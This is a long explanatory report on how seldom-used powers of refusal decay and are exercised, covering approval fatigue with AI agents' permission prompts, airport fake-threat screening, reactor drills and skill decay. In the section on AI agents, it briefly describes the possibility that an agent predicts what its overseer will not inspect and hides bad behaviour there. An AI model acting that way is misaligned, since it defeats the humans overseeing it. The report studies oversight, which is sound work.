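# Injected rejections, drills and random audits: exercising a veto that is rarely needed

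## Why the power to refuse can decay when it is seldom used

Many safeguards consist of a person or body with the power to refuse. A compliance officer can block a payment, a plant operator can shut down a process, a monarch can withhold assent from a bill, and a programmer can reject a command proposed by an AI agent (a program that works through multi-step tasks on its own). This report calls any such person or body an overseer. Veto capacity is the overseer's ability to notice what should be refused, make the refusal take effect, and threaten it credibly.

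When things go well, the overseer has little to refuse, so months or decades can pass without anyone finding out whether a refusal would still work. There are also good reasons to think that disuse itself weakens the power to refuse. Airports, power plants, tax offices and software companies therefore exercise this power deliberately, through fake threats, rehearsed emergencies, planned outages and random inspections. Researchers now propose similar exercises for the people and programs that supervise AI.

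### What a count of zero can mean

Suppose an engineer supervises an AI coding agent that asks permission before it runs a command. Over several months she approves 5,000 requests and rejects none. Her employer wants to know whether she would reject a harmful command, but can't tell from this count.

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic grants that most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but still suspects that many users approve them by reflex. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls this habit approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Yet users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, so they are clearly able to refuse. Plans may contain more to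 object to, or users may read plans but not prompts.

The flattering explanation of the engineer's record is that the agent proposes only what the engineer will approve. The political scientist Carl Friedrich (1937), in *Constitutional Government and Politics*, called this the rule of anticipated reactions. His example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official of the British Foreign Office. When asked how much public opinion influenced foreign policy, Crowe could name only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which the public had forced the Office to change course. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked a large influence that left hardly any trace. Officials deliberated almost daily about how Parliament and the public would react to a move, and by guessing correctly they avoided having to reverse themselves.

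The formal rule is narrower than the story, however. It applies when an observer has seen at least one reversal, and it lets the observer infer that whoever forced it probably has influence throughout the setting. Venezuela was such a reversal in Crowe's case, but the engineer has none, so the rule does not yet support crediting her with influence. If she had refused forty commands in her first month and none since, the flattering explanation would be more plausible, although someone who grew tired in the second month would leave the same record.

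The other explanation is that she has stopped looking. Anthropic checked for this with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command (approving it did nothing). Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than the engineer has. Some of the decline may also reflect a difference in who was tested late, since fast clickers reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it had to justify an automated classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even allowing for these problems, a miss rate above 80% on blatant cases suggests that many people had stopped looking.

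We can infer little from the engineer's zero refusals in 5,000 proposals. Let *N* be the number of proposals, *p* the share that deserve refusal, and *h* her hit rate, the share of those that she catches. The expected number of justified refusals is *N* × *p* × *h*. Her record implies, with 95% confidence, that *p* × *h* is below about 3/5,000. If she catches every bad command, there were at most about three. If her hit rate equals the testers' 13.6%, she could have approved about 22 bad commands, and at a hit rate of 1%, about 300. The count constrains only the product *p* × *h*, so measuring *h* requires showing her items already known to be bad.

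The record also contains no false alarms, meaning harmless commands wrongly refused. A careful person who reads 5,000 terse commands will presumably misjudge a few, so the absence of false alarms is mild evidence against close reading.

If an employer demands more refusals, an engineer may reject one command in ten just to look diligent, which proves very little. Some regulators have leaned towards such a demand. Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found European and British guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if the human reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. He objects that people mostly override algorithms badly. American judges, for instance, frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary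 Principle* (2026) recommends reading rejection rates only alongside reviews of actual cases. It also cautions that a low number of appeals may mean that people do not know the procedure or fear the consequences of using it.

Visible effort is also a poor guide to the quality of oversight. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants overseeing AI agents actively tested the work and reviewed the results, but did not run the particular check that could have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied widely. A high approval rate can also hide real supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites usage data suggesting that experienced users both approve automatically and interrupt their agents more often, so counting rejected prompts would miss much of their supervision.

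### Detection, execution and credibility

The capacity to veto has three parts, and any of them can fail while the others hold. Detection is noticing what is wrong. Execution is having the authority, procedure and fallback that make a refusal work. Credibility means that those the overseer supervises expect a refusal when there is cause for one.

Work on AI oversight mostly deals with detection and execution. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as monitoring plus intervening, and point out that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have the control to take it. People who have responsibility but no control provide an illusion of oversight. Stopping one process often stops others that depend on it, and a switch that halts a dangerous process is of limited use if essential services halt too. *How Could AI Eliminate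 Humanity* (2026) therefore counts an independent fallback as part of the capacity to intervene, along with observability and effective authority.

The classic account of how disuse harms the first two parts is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. It concerns process plants and cockpits, where a machine does the normal work and a person must take over when it fails. Citing earlier vigilance studies, Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. (In a related finding, the prevalence effect, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.) An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers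 without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, yet asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are acceptable, which Bainbridge called an impossible task.

Taking over is harder still. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. The fine timing this requires fades without practice, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may now control the process like a novice. Knowledge of the plant fades as well, because people retrieve quickly only what they use often. An operator who has not been running the process also lacks a current picture of it. Manual operators used to come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to build that picture, but an emergency doesn't leave time for this. The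 operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. She also worried that the plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. Her paper is a short argument based on scattered studies and plant experience. Others have since measured how emergency skills fade without practice.

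The ability to carry out a veto can also decay for reasons unrelated to skill. The manager with authority to stop the line may leave without anyone inheriting that authority, or the backup may turn out to run on the system it was meant to replace. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that still appear to give people control while their actual control weakens. It proposes checking afterwards whether reviewers were actually able to change outcomes.

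The clearest cases of a veto losing credibility are constitutional. The British monarch may still refuse assent to a bill, but UK Parliament's *Royal Assent* describes assent as a formality today. The last refusal came in 1708, when Queen Anne turned down a bill on the Scottish militia, according to the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders*. No minister now drafts a bill with such a refusal in mind. Canada's federal government has a similar power to annul provincial laws. On the law blog ABlawg, Dalwood (2024) reports that it annulled 65 laws between 1867 and 1896, 31 between 1896 and 1920, and 16 between 1920 and 1943, a fall from about two a year to fewer than one. The power remains in the text of the constitution, but the legal scholar Richard Albert argues that it has lost its binding force, which he calls constitutional desuetude.

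Disuse alone may not explain why these vetoes were lost. The Canadian jurist Peter Hogg, whom Dalwood quotes, holds that judicial review and democratic responsibility left no room for the power. If so, disuse was partly a symptom of its decline. Many people are also glad that both vetoes are gone. A safeguard against dangerous machinery differs because nobody has decided that it should lapse.

An overseer's reputation can also undermine their skill. An overseer known to be strict receives few bad proposals and so gets little practice at spotting them. The reputation may keep deterring bad proposals well after the skill has faded, and those under supervision may take years to find out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem: when human reviewers cannot keep up with AI agents, their scrutiny can start to weaken long before any particular failure gets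 through.

### Four ways to exercise a refusal

The deliberate exercises differ mainly in whom they test: the overseer, the people or programs under supervision, or the machinery between the two.

An injected test is a fake or deliberately faulty item slipped into real work to see whether the overseer catches it. For example, a shop owner might send in a customer who looks sixteen to buy beer, to test whether the cashier asks for identification. Because the owner deliberately chose a bad item, they can observe the hit rate *h* directly.

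In an injected rejection, the overseer turns down an acceptable item because a rule or a random draw calls for it. Dog owners do something similar when they call a dog away from a harmless smell to keep it in the habit of coming, and they learn whether it comes. The exercise tests whether those who receive the refusal stop, argue or find a way round it. It shows almost nothing about how well the overseer spots problems, because the rejected item had none.

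A drill rehearses an emergency response when there is no emergency. In a school fire drill, the headteacher knows that nothing is burning. The drill tests the equipment and people needed to carry out the response, including whether the bell can be heard in the gym, whether the back door opens, and whether someone has the list of names at the assembly point.

In a random audit, ticket inspectors might draw their tram routes by lot and check everyone on board. Targeting the routes with the worst reputation would probably catch more fare-dodgers per hour, but it could not show how common fare-dodging is across the network. Such an audit tests the passengers, and the chance of a check may deter them. Where an overseer has already approved the cases, a random audit also tests the overseer, because it shows what slipped past, which is roughly *p* × (1 − *h*) of all proposals. With the hit rate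 *h* from injected tests, one can then solve for *p*, the figure that the engineer's employer was missing.

Such exercises have costs, one of which Bainbridge identified early. She thought it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often to keep its operator vigilant, because the operator would then stop trusting it, although giving the watcher more to find is a common suggestion for improving vigilance. She preferred a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator, though she noted that unforeseen faults can't be simulated.

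### Why the question has reached AI agents

Users of AI agents are in the position of Bainbridge's operator. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer." The user has to pursue her own goal while approving steps that the agent produces faster than she can read, and she gets tired. Over a longer period, she also does less of the underlying work herself and loses some of the knowledge she would need to judge it.

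The paper then adds a step that has no counterpart in a chemical plant. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals from users, including approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads fluently, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which then receive less scrutiny. An agent that can predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could also hide bad behaviour there. Friedrich's rule applies here too, except that the agent anticipates the overseer's attention, whereas the Foreign Office anticipated the public's judgement. Either kind of anticipation produces a record without refusals.

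Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its support comes from older kinds of automation, early studies and users' self-reports. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is still unfolding. That seems right, but it shows only that the new task is harder, not that people will fail to learn it.

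One response is to stop asking the human to make routine refusals. In August 2026 Anthropic began making its classifier the default way to approve or block Claude Code's actions for most individual and team subscribers. Given what its testers let through, manual approval is hard to defend. But after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software can return to manual approvals if the agent is making no progress, and the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The person therefore gets the decision back when something is unusual or the stakes are high, possibly after hours without reading any commands.

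Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human reviewers in practice. They propose tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent, since a falling rate may mean that reviewers are acquiescing, not that the agent has improved. They would also have people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and have someone re-examine past decisions. Employers would plant known errors in the agent's output and respond to a missed one by giving the reviewer a break, different duties or retraining. They acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer can use for other purposes, and that it is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. For example, a reviewer judged on catching planted errors has an incentive to learn what planted errors look like.

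## Fake threats on airport X-ray screens

Airports already plant fake weapons in X-ray images of bags for security officers to catch, a practice called threat image projection. At one European airport, 728 officers saw about 1.2 million of these fakes in four years while checking cabin bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) used the records to examine whether officers who catch fakes also catch real weapons.

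Each fake threat is an X-ray picture of a weapon, stored in a library. The airport's two types of X-ray machine each had a library of about 1,000 pictures. Most showed homemade bombs, and the rest showed mainly guns and knives. Each item was pictured from four angles. When a passenger's bag goes through the machine, the software occasionally merges one of these pictures into the image of the bag at a random position. At this airport, it did this to about 2.9% of bags, within the usual range of 1% to 4%.

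The screener doesn't know which images contain a fake. If she suspects a prohibited item, she presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, she has to examine the image of the bag again with the fake removed, because the bag might also hold a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive.

The software records every hit and miss. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has airport security directors check the scores every month and send anyone below a target to remedial training. The target is secret, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the federal audit office, GAO.

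Airports also hope that the fakes make screeners better at finding real weapons. Whether they do is a separate question from whether the score is any good, and most of the evidence on this training effect comes from laboratories.

### Why people miss rare targets

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss rare targets. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for targets in simulated baggage screening. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). Others have since found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

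Searchers seem to adapt to what they have been finding. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that when targets are rare, searchers answer "no" faster and look at fewer objects in each image. This is a reasonable way to save effort as long as no target appears.

Some of the misses may be hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer and found that they often caught their own mistakes, so they had seen the target but responded too quickly. But later work, which Chen and Howe summarise, found that a chance to correct helps mainly in easy searches. In difficult ones, people still miss rare targets after confirming their answers. Reading a cluttered suitcase is presumably closer to a difficult search, so asking screeners to confirm their answers would probably not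 remove the need for fake threats.

How often each item appears also matters. Researchers at Duke University analysed more than 20 million searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players inspect simulated bags. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that players found the 30 rarest items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags. Half of all the bags contained something to find, so players had plenty of practice at finding things in general. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* that his team has replicated the effect several times. This suggests that an airport screener who regularly catches fake pistols may still be out of practice at spotting an unusual bomb.

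### Seeing better or saying yes more often

A screener whose hit rate rises may have become better at recognising weapons, or she may just flag bags more readily. Psychologists call the first an increase in sensitivity, which is how well a person tells targets from clutter. They call the second a change of criterion, which is how suspicious something has to look before the person flags it.

One can calculate sensitivity and the criterion from the hit rate *H* and the false alarm rate *F*. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). The criterion *c* is −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], and a higher *c* means more reluctance to say yes.

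In this invented example, a screener examines 100 bags with a weapon and 1,000 without one. The first row shows her usual performance, and the other two show ways she might find more weapons.

| | Weapons found (of 100) | Harmless bags flagged (of 1,000) | Sensitivity *d′* | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual performance | 70 | 50 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Says yes more readily | 86 | 140 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
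| Recognises weapons better | 86 | 50 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

(In the last row *c* falls a little although she flags no more harmless bags. The formula measures the criterion from the midpoint between the two kinds of bag, and that midpoint moves when weapons become easier to recognise.)

Her hit rate is the same in the second and third rows, but in the second she flags 90 more harmless bags per thousand. At an airport that checks 100,000 bags a day, this would add about 9,000 hand searches. An airport might accept the extra searches to keep a bomb off a plane, but it should be aware of them.

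When targets are rare, people reliably become more reluctant to report one. The studies that Chen and Howe review conflict on whether rarity also makes people worse at telling targets from clutter. If it only makes them more reluctant, fake threats that undo this effect will increase both hits and false alarms.

### Making targets less rare

Most attempts to eliminate the prevalence effect have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list many of them in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Researchers have used eye trackers to show people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, made them wait before answering, and shown them half of the items at a time. Filming people improved their detection overall, but the gap between rare and common targets remained just as large. One team eliminated the effect by asking people to pick the item that looked most like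 the target, but in a real queue this would mean flagging something in every bag. The effect came back when another team also asked whether the chosen item really was a target.

Wolfe's group had more success in 2007 with bursts of frequent targets. Volunteers searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, and got no feedback. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images in which half contained a target and volunteers learned whether they had been right. The volunteers then missed targets no more often in the 2% images than in the 50% ones. But they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. Peltier and Becker (2017) write in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* that, of the seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only the bursts increased detection of rare targets. Chen and Howe credit the group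 with one more partial success. People found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but a frequent water bottle didn't help them find a rare gun.

In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues repeated the bursts with newly trained US airport screeners. The screeners again became more willing to say yes, both during a burst and in the ordinary images after it, and this time their sensitivity rose as well. A study of cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, had found the same. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, so an airport would have to keep repeating the bursts.

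Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the task, which is closer to what airports do, and called these extra images probe trials. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among slightly misshapen Ls, with a T in 10% of the images. The researchers added 50 probes to 250 ordinary images and showed a red circle around the T after each probe. This raised the hit rate on the ordinary images about as much as a single burst did.

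The second experiment tested whether the benefit spreads to other targets. Students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the probes showed each letter. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more the students improved at finding it, and they did not improve at finding a letter that never appeared.

Eye tracking in the third experiment helped to explain this. With probes, the hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, although people looked at about as many items before giving up. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, but they were no better at recognising a target once they looked at it. The probes mainly changed where people looked first, drawing their eyes towards shapes like those in the probes, which helps with similar targets but does little for others.

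The fourth experiment left out the feedback for some participants. Probes raised the hit rate from 68.7% to 74.4% overall, and the improvement was not reliably larger for people who got feedback. This suggests that probes help mainly by making targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because without it people miss about 30% of probes, and a missed probe can't change their expectations. They also point out that the feedback group found more targets overall, 75.1% against 68.0%. But that comparison includes the blocks without probes, in which neither group received feedback, so the feedback group may simply have contained better searchers.

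A small training study described by the Illinois News Bureau also suggests that practice is specific. Its 16 volunteers got better at spotting knives in X-rayed luggage, but lost the advantage when the researchers changed the sizes of the knives. The match need not be exact, however, since the guns and knives in Wolfe's 2007 bursts were different examples from those in the ordinary images. Becker and colleagues suggest that a varied supply of fakes might get people to look for weapons as a category, but nobody has shown this yet. Another approach, which doesn't depend on guessing what the next weapon will look like, is to train people on harmless items. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* (2021) reports that novices who learned to recognise 14 kinds of permitted item could then search simulated bags effectively by noticing what didn't belong.

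### Why the experiments disagree

Chen and Howe had hoped to improve breast screening in Australia, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. They proposed having one person read each image and using the time saved for catch trials, which are fake images that always contain a target. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The volunteers knew about the fakes because no clinic could hide such a scheme from its radiologists.

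In the first experiment, people looked for a faint T against a noisy background. Hits rose compared with double reading, false alarms probably rose too, and there was weak evidence that sensitivity improved. The second experiment used fuzzy discs to represent tumours and sharp-edged discs to represent harmless lumps. Hits rose again, but false alarms almost tripled to about 20%, and sensitivity didn't improve. Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial.

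The results probably differ mainly because the tasks differed in how easily people could mistake something harmless for the target. Becker's students hardly ever took an L for a T, and their false alarm rates stayed around 2% or lower. When so few harmless items look suspicious, people can become much readier to say yes with few extra false alarms. In Chen and Howe's second experiment, many harmless patches resembled a tumour, so people who became readier to say yes flagged many of them. Becker and colleagues suspect that their probes improved sensitivity, but concede that false alarms were too rare to calculate it.

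Chen and Howe offer a further explanation for the bursts. Rarity had reduced sensitivity among the 2013 screeners and the cytologists, so the bursts could restore it. In the 2007 study, rarity had shifted only the criterion.

Chen and Howe also set a harder test for fakes, because they compared them with adding a second observer, whereas Becker compared people with and without probes. Their two screening schemes also combined opinions differently. With catch trials, a second reviewer could overrule the first reviewer's "no", so some of the extra hits and false alarms may come from the review rather than the fakes. Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial observers, nearly all of them students, so I would not treat the result as conclusive about fakes in medicine, but it is a good reason to count false alarms.

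These experiments all used a larger share of fakes than airports do. Targets, real and planted together, appeared in about one image in six in Wolfe's 2007 bursts study, and in 25% to 44% of images in the studies by Becker and by Chen and Howe. Airports add fakes to 1% to 4% of bags, which is roughly the prevalence that Wolfe's group used to produce the problem. Each kind of weapon is rarer still, and at the European airport, where knives made up around 15% of the library, a screener would see a fake knife in about one bag in 230. A few fakes may well help, but the laboratory gains are a poor guide to how much.

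Becker and colleagues cite a little evidence from real checkpoints that detection rose at airports that had adopted threat image projection, compared with those that had not, and that screeners found the work more engaging. But performance data on the US system are secret, so outsiders can't easily work out how many fake threats, or which ones, help most.

### Whether screeners can tell the fakes

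A fake also has to look like a real threat. If screeners can spot it by some flaw in the picture, they may get good at finding those flaws rather than real threats.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, first interviewed nine screeners about how they recognize fake threats. Five mentioned bad positioning, such as a weapon that appears to pass through the heel of a shoe or a bomb that floats at an angle above a laptop lying flat. Four said some images were technically fine but showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse.

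The researchers then had 51 screeners from a European airport rate 600 images from its machines, with at least 12 people rating each image. After correcting for the extra fakes in their sample that screeners had missed, they found that 24% of the images showed a visible flaw, or artifact, and 26% showed an implausible scenario. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images. The figure was 65% when the software had put the weapon among loose items in a tray, such as shoes and jackets, but only 8% when it had put the weapon in a packed bag, where the contents are so jumbled that almost any position looks possible.

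These figures don't measure how often a screener at work recognises a fake. The raters knew that every image contained one, had just spent an hour learning about artifacts, and could display a red frame around the weapon. When asked simply whether an image looked artificial, they said yes for only 14%. But they could report only the flaws they noticed, and screeners see so few real bombs that they may not know how a fake one differs. The study included no real weapons for comparison, so it could not test whether people can tell real weapons from fake ones.

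An obvious remedy is to put more of the fakes in bags, though the researchers advise keeping some in trays because screeners might otherwise stop checking trays carefully. Airports can also prepare complete images of a bag with a weapon inside and discard the unconvincing ones. This works only where screeners can't see the real luggage, since they would notice that the bag on the belt is not the one on the screen.

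### What a high score is worth

The best check on the fakes is to compare them with real objects. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items through security. The researchers matched 1,184 of these tests with the same screeners' scores on fakes. Screeners who caught more fakes also caught more of the real objects. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on fakes had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would mean a hit rate of about 85% for a screener who would otherwise be at the average of 79%.

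So the score does separate better screeners from worse ones, though an earlier study had found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another. But it overstates everyone's performance, because screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real objects. By the end of the four years they were catching around 90% of the fakes. A manager who takes that to mean a 10% miss rate may be expecting only half as many misses as the covert tests would find.

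Even the 79% probably overstates the chance of catching a terrorist. The odds of detection were almost nine-tenths lower in the tests designed to be hardest than in the easiest, and a careful attacker would presumably choose something difficult to detect.

Peltier and Becker give a far more alarming figure, that baggage screeners miss as many as 95% of targets. It appears to come from covert tests that the US Department of Homeland Security ran in 2015. People in those tests carried disabled handguns and simulated explosives on their bodies, according to a footnote in GAO's *Aviation Security* (2020). The failures are therefore very weak evidence of how well screeners read X-rays of bags.

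An individual's score also has to be based on enough fakes, because some people will happen to get easy images. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. In the first half-year, 93 fakes per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for a first impression. Decisions that affect someone's job call for at least 0.8, which took 159 fakes per person in the first half-year. By the last half-year it took 324, and 82% of screeners saw fewer than that.

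A monthly check is even less reliable. Screeners at this airport saw about 345 fakes in a half-year, or fewer than 60 a month. The Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted the data well, predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test. If a test has reliability *r*, one *k* times as long has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). By that formula, a month of fakes would have had a reliability of about 0.6, even in the first half-year. Unless American screeners see many more fakes, the TSA's monthly reviews probably send some people to retraining because of bad luck.

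Reliability fell over the four years because more screeners scored near the top, which made them hard to tell apart. They may have improved through experience and training, or they may have learned to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, but someone who worked there throughout could have seen the same weapon four or five times. Buser and colleagues could not separate skill from familiarity. They recommend replacing the fakes that are easiest to spot once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

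The score also leaves out false alarms. The software counted the bags that screeners rejected, but many of those held only a minor banned item, such as a large bottle of shampoo, so the researchers couldn't tell which rejections were mistakes. A screener could therefore raise her score by rejecting more bags, as in the second row of the table above. The queue for hand searches would limit this, but nobody could detect it from the score alone. Images of complete bags would help here too, because an airport could include some that it knows to be harmless.

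Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as fakes may come to assume that a bag is safe once the message after a button press reports no fake in it. That habit would be dangerous, because a bag that looks suspicious but contains no fake may hold a real weapon. Frequent covert tests remind people that some threats are physical objects. They also cover pat-downs and hand searches, which fakes on a screen can't test.

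Covert tests, however, work only if screeners don't realise they are being tested. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat its local covert tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than when local staff ran the tests, according to GAO. Officials suspected that screeners had been recognising the local testers. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the screeners didn't know, and one airport had to borrow government employees and customs staff.

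The fakes can also stop without anyone at headquarters noticing. The projection software didn't work with new X-ray machines at some American airports, so it stayed off for an extended period. Some older machines couldn't send their results automatically, and staff didn't always send them by hand. In 2013 nearly 14% of airports reported no results. The TSA had no procedure for checking whether every airport had reported, so it could not be sure that screeners were getting the retraining its rules required. GAO recommended that airports submit complete results, and now lists that recommendation as implemented.

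## Control-room, fire and lifeboat drills

A screener who catches a fake weapon gets a message, and the queue moves on. This gives her practice at noticing threats, but staff need a drill to practise clearing the terminal. Nuclear power stations depend on drills more than most workplaces do, because an operator can spend a whole career there without seeing a serious accident.

### Shutting down a simulated reactor

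On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor for more than two hours. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it, and about half of the core melted.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* traces the accident to human, institutional and mechanical failures. Faulty equipment started it, and the operators' mistakes made a minor incident serious. But the commission called their training "deficient" and concluded that it had left them unprepared. They had practised on a simulator, but it couldn't reproduce the conditions they faced, in which the water level rose in one part of the system while the pressure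 fell.

In 1987, simulator training became a requirement for keeping an operator's licence, according to the Federal Register (1994). The current rule, 10 CFR 55.59, which FindLaw reproduces, requires every licensed operator to complete a requalification programme lasting no more than 24 months, with a written examination and an annual operating test. The operating test combines a walk through the plant with a session on a simulator, or on the plant itself if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves, according to FindLaw's *Operating tests*. Operators who don't pass can't renew their licences, under the rules published on eCFR. NRC inspectors also check how well the simulator performs and how its owner maintains it.

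In an invented but fairly typical exercise, the instructor uses a computer to simulate a break in one of the thin tubes of a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor turns clean water into steam for the turbine. The first alarm comes from a radiation detector on the steam side. At about the same time, the water level and pressure on the reactor side start to drop. Either sign alone could have several causes, but together they point to a broken tube. The crew opens the procedure for a leak, starts another pump to replace the lost water, and works out how fast the water is escaping. If the pump can't keep up, the procedure calls for a shutdown. An operator turns the trip switch, which should make the control rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds.

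Suppose the instructor has also programmed that switch to do nothing. An operator who checks the rod positions and the power level will notice the failure and try another way of dropping the rods, while one who assumes the switch worked will go on to the next step with the reactor still running. Once the rods are in, the crew still has to close off the damaged steam generator, cool the reactor through the others, and lower its pressure until the leak stops.

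The simulator exercise tests both detection and execution, using a fault that no owner would create in a real reactor. (A software company can switch off some of its real servers, because others can take over.) However, the exercise leaves out the consequences of stopping. A real shutdown can cost the owner days of electricity sales, and an operator who stops a healthy reactor will have to explain why. Neither consequence applies in the simulator, so someone could pass every test and still hesitate too long in the real control room. A rehearsal of stopping an AI system that nobody depends on would have the same weakness.

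### How quickly unused skills fade

How often people need such practice depends on how fast they forget. The standard reference is a meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998). It pooled 189 comparisons, from 53 articles, of people's performance at the end of training and after a period without practice. Tatel (2023) reports its results in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* and repeats the analysis on studies from the same era, but includes only skills with a physical component. Arthur's team had also counted tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables.

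The table gives the average loss in standard deviations, with the number of results in brackets. A loss of one standard deviation would drop an average trainee to about the 16th percentile of the newly trained group.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all tasks | Tatel's repeat, accuracy of physical skills |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 0.0 (3) | counted in the next row |
| Up to 7 days | 1.0 (89) | 0.1 (91) |
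| 8 to 14 days | 1.5 (13) | 0.8 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.9 (19) | 0.7 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.7 (33) | 0.7 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.4 (7) | 0.2 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.0 (11) | 1.1 (6) |
| More than a year | 1.3 (3) | 2.5 (7) |

(Elsewhere in his text, Tatel gives the 1998 loss after more than a year as 1.4.)

Arthur's figures don't rise steadily. Each row pools different experiments, so the tasks change with the length of the gap, and a hard task tested after a week can show a larger loss than an easy one tested after two months. Half of the results come from gaps of a week or less, so they help little in scheduling annual drills. In Tatel's column, physical skills hold up well for a week and then fade, but the figure for more than a year depends on only seven results.

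Tatel then added newer research, for a total of 1,352 results from 457 sources, and treated time as continuous. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations per month and speed by about 0.06. By this estimate, people lose one standard deviation of accuracy in nine to twelve months. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), reports the loss as a share of the gain from training. Half of the gain in accuracy was gone after about six and a half months, and half of the gain in speed after thirteen.

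These averages suggest that reactor operators who practised only for their yearly test would have lost more than half of the accuracy they gained in training by the time they took it. The continuing programme therefore probably matters more than the examination. But the averages are only a rough guide to any one job. The length of the gap accounted for about 14% of the variation in accuracy results, so most of it came from other factors, such as the kind of task. Very few of the gaps studied were as long as those between emergencies. Of the 493 gaps in Tatel's data, 29 were longer than six months and 14 longer than a year.

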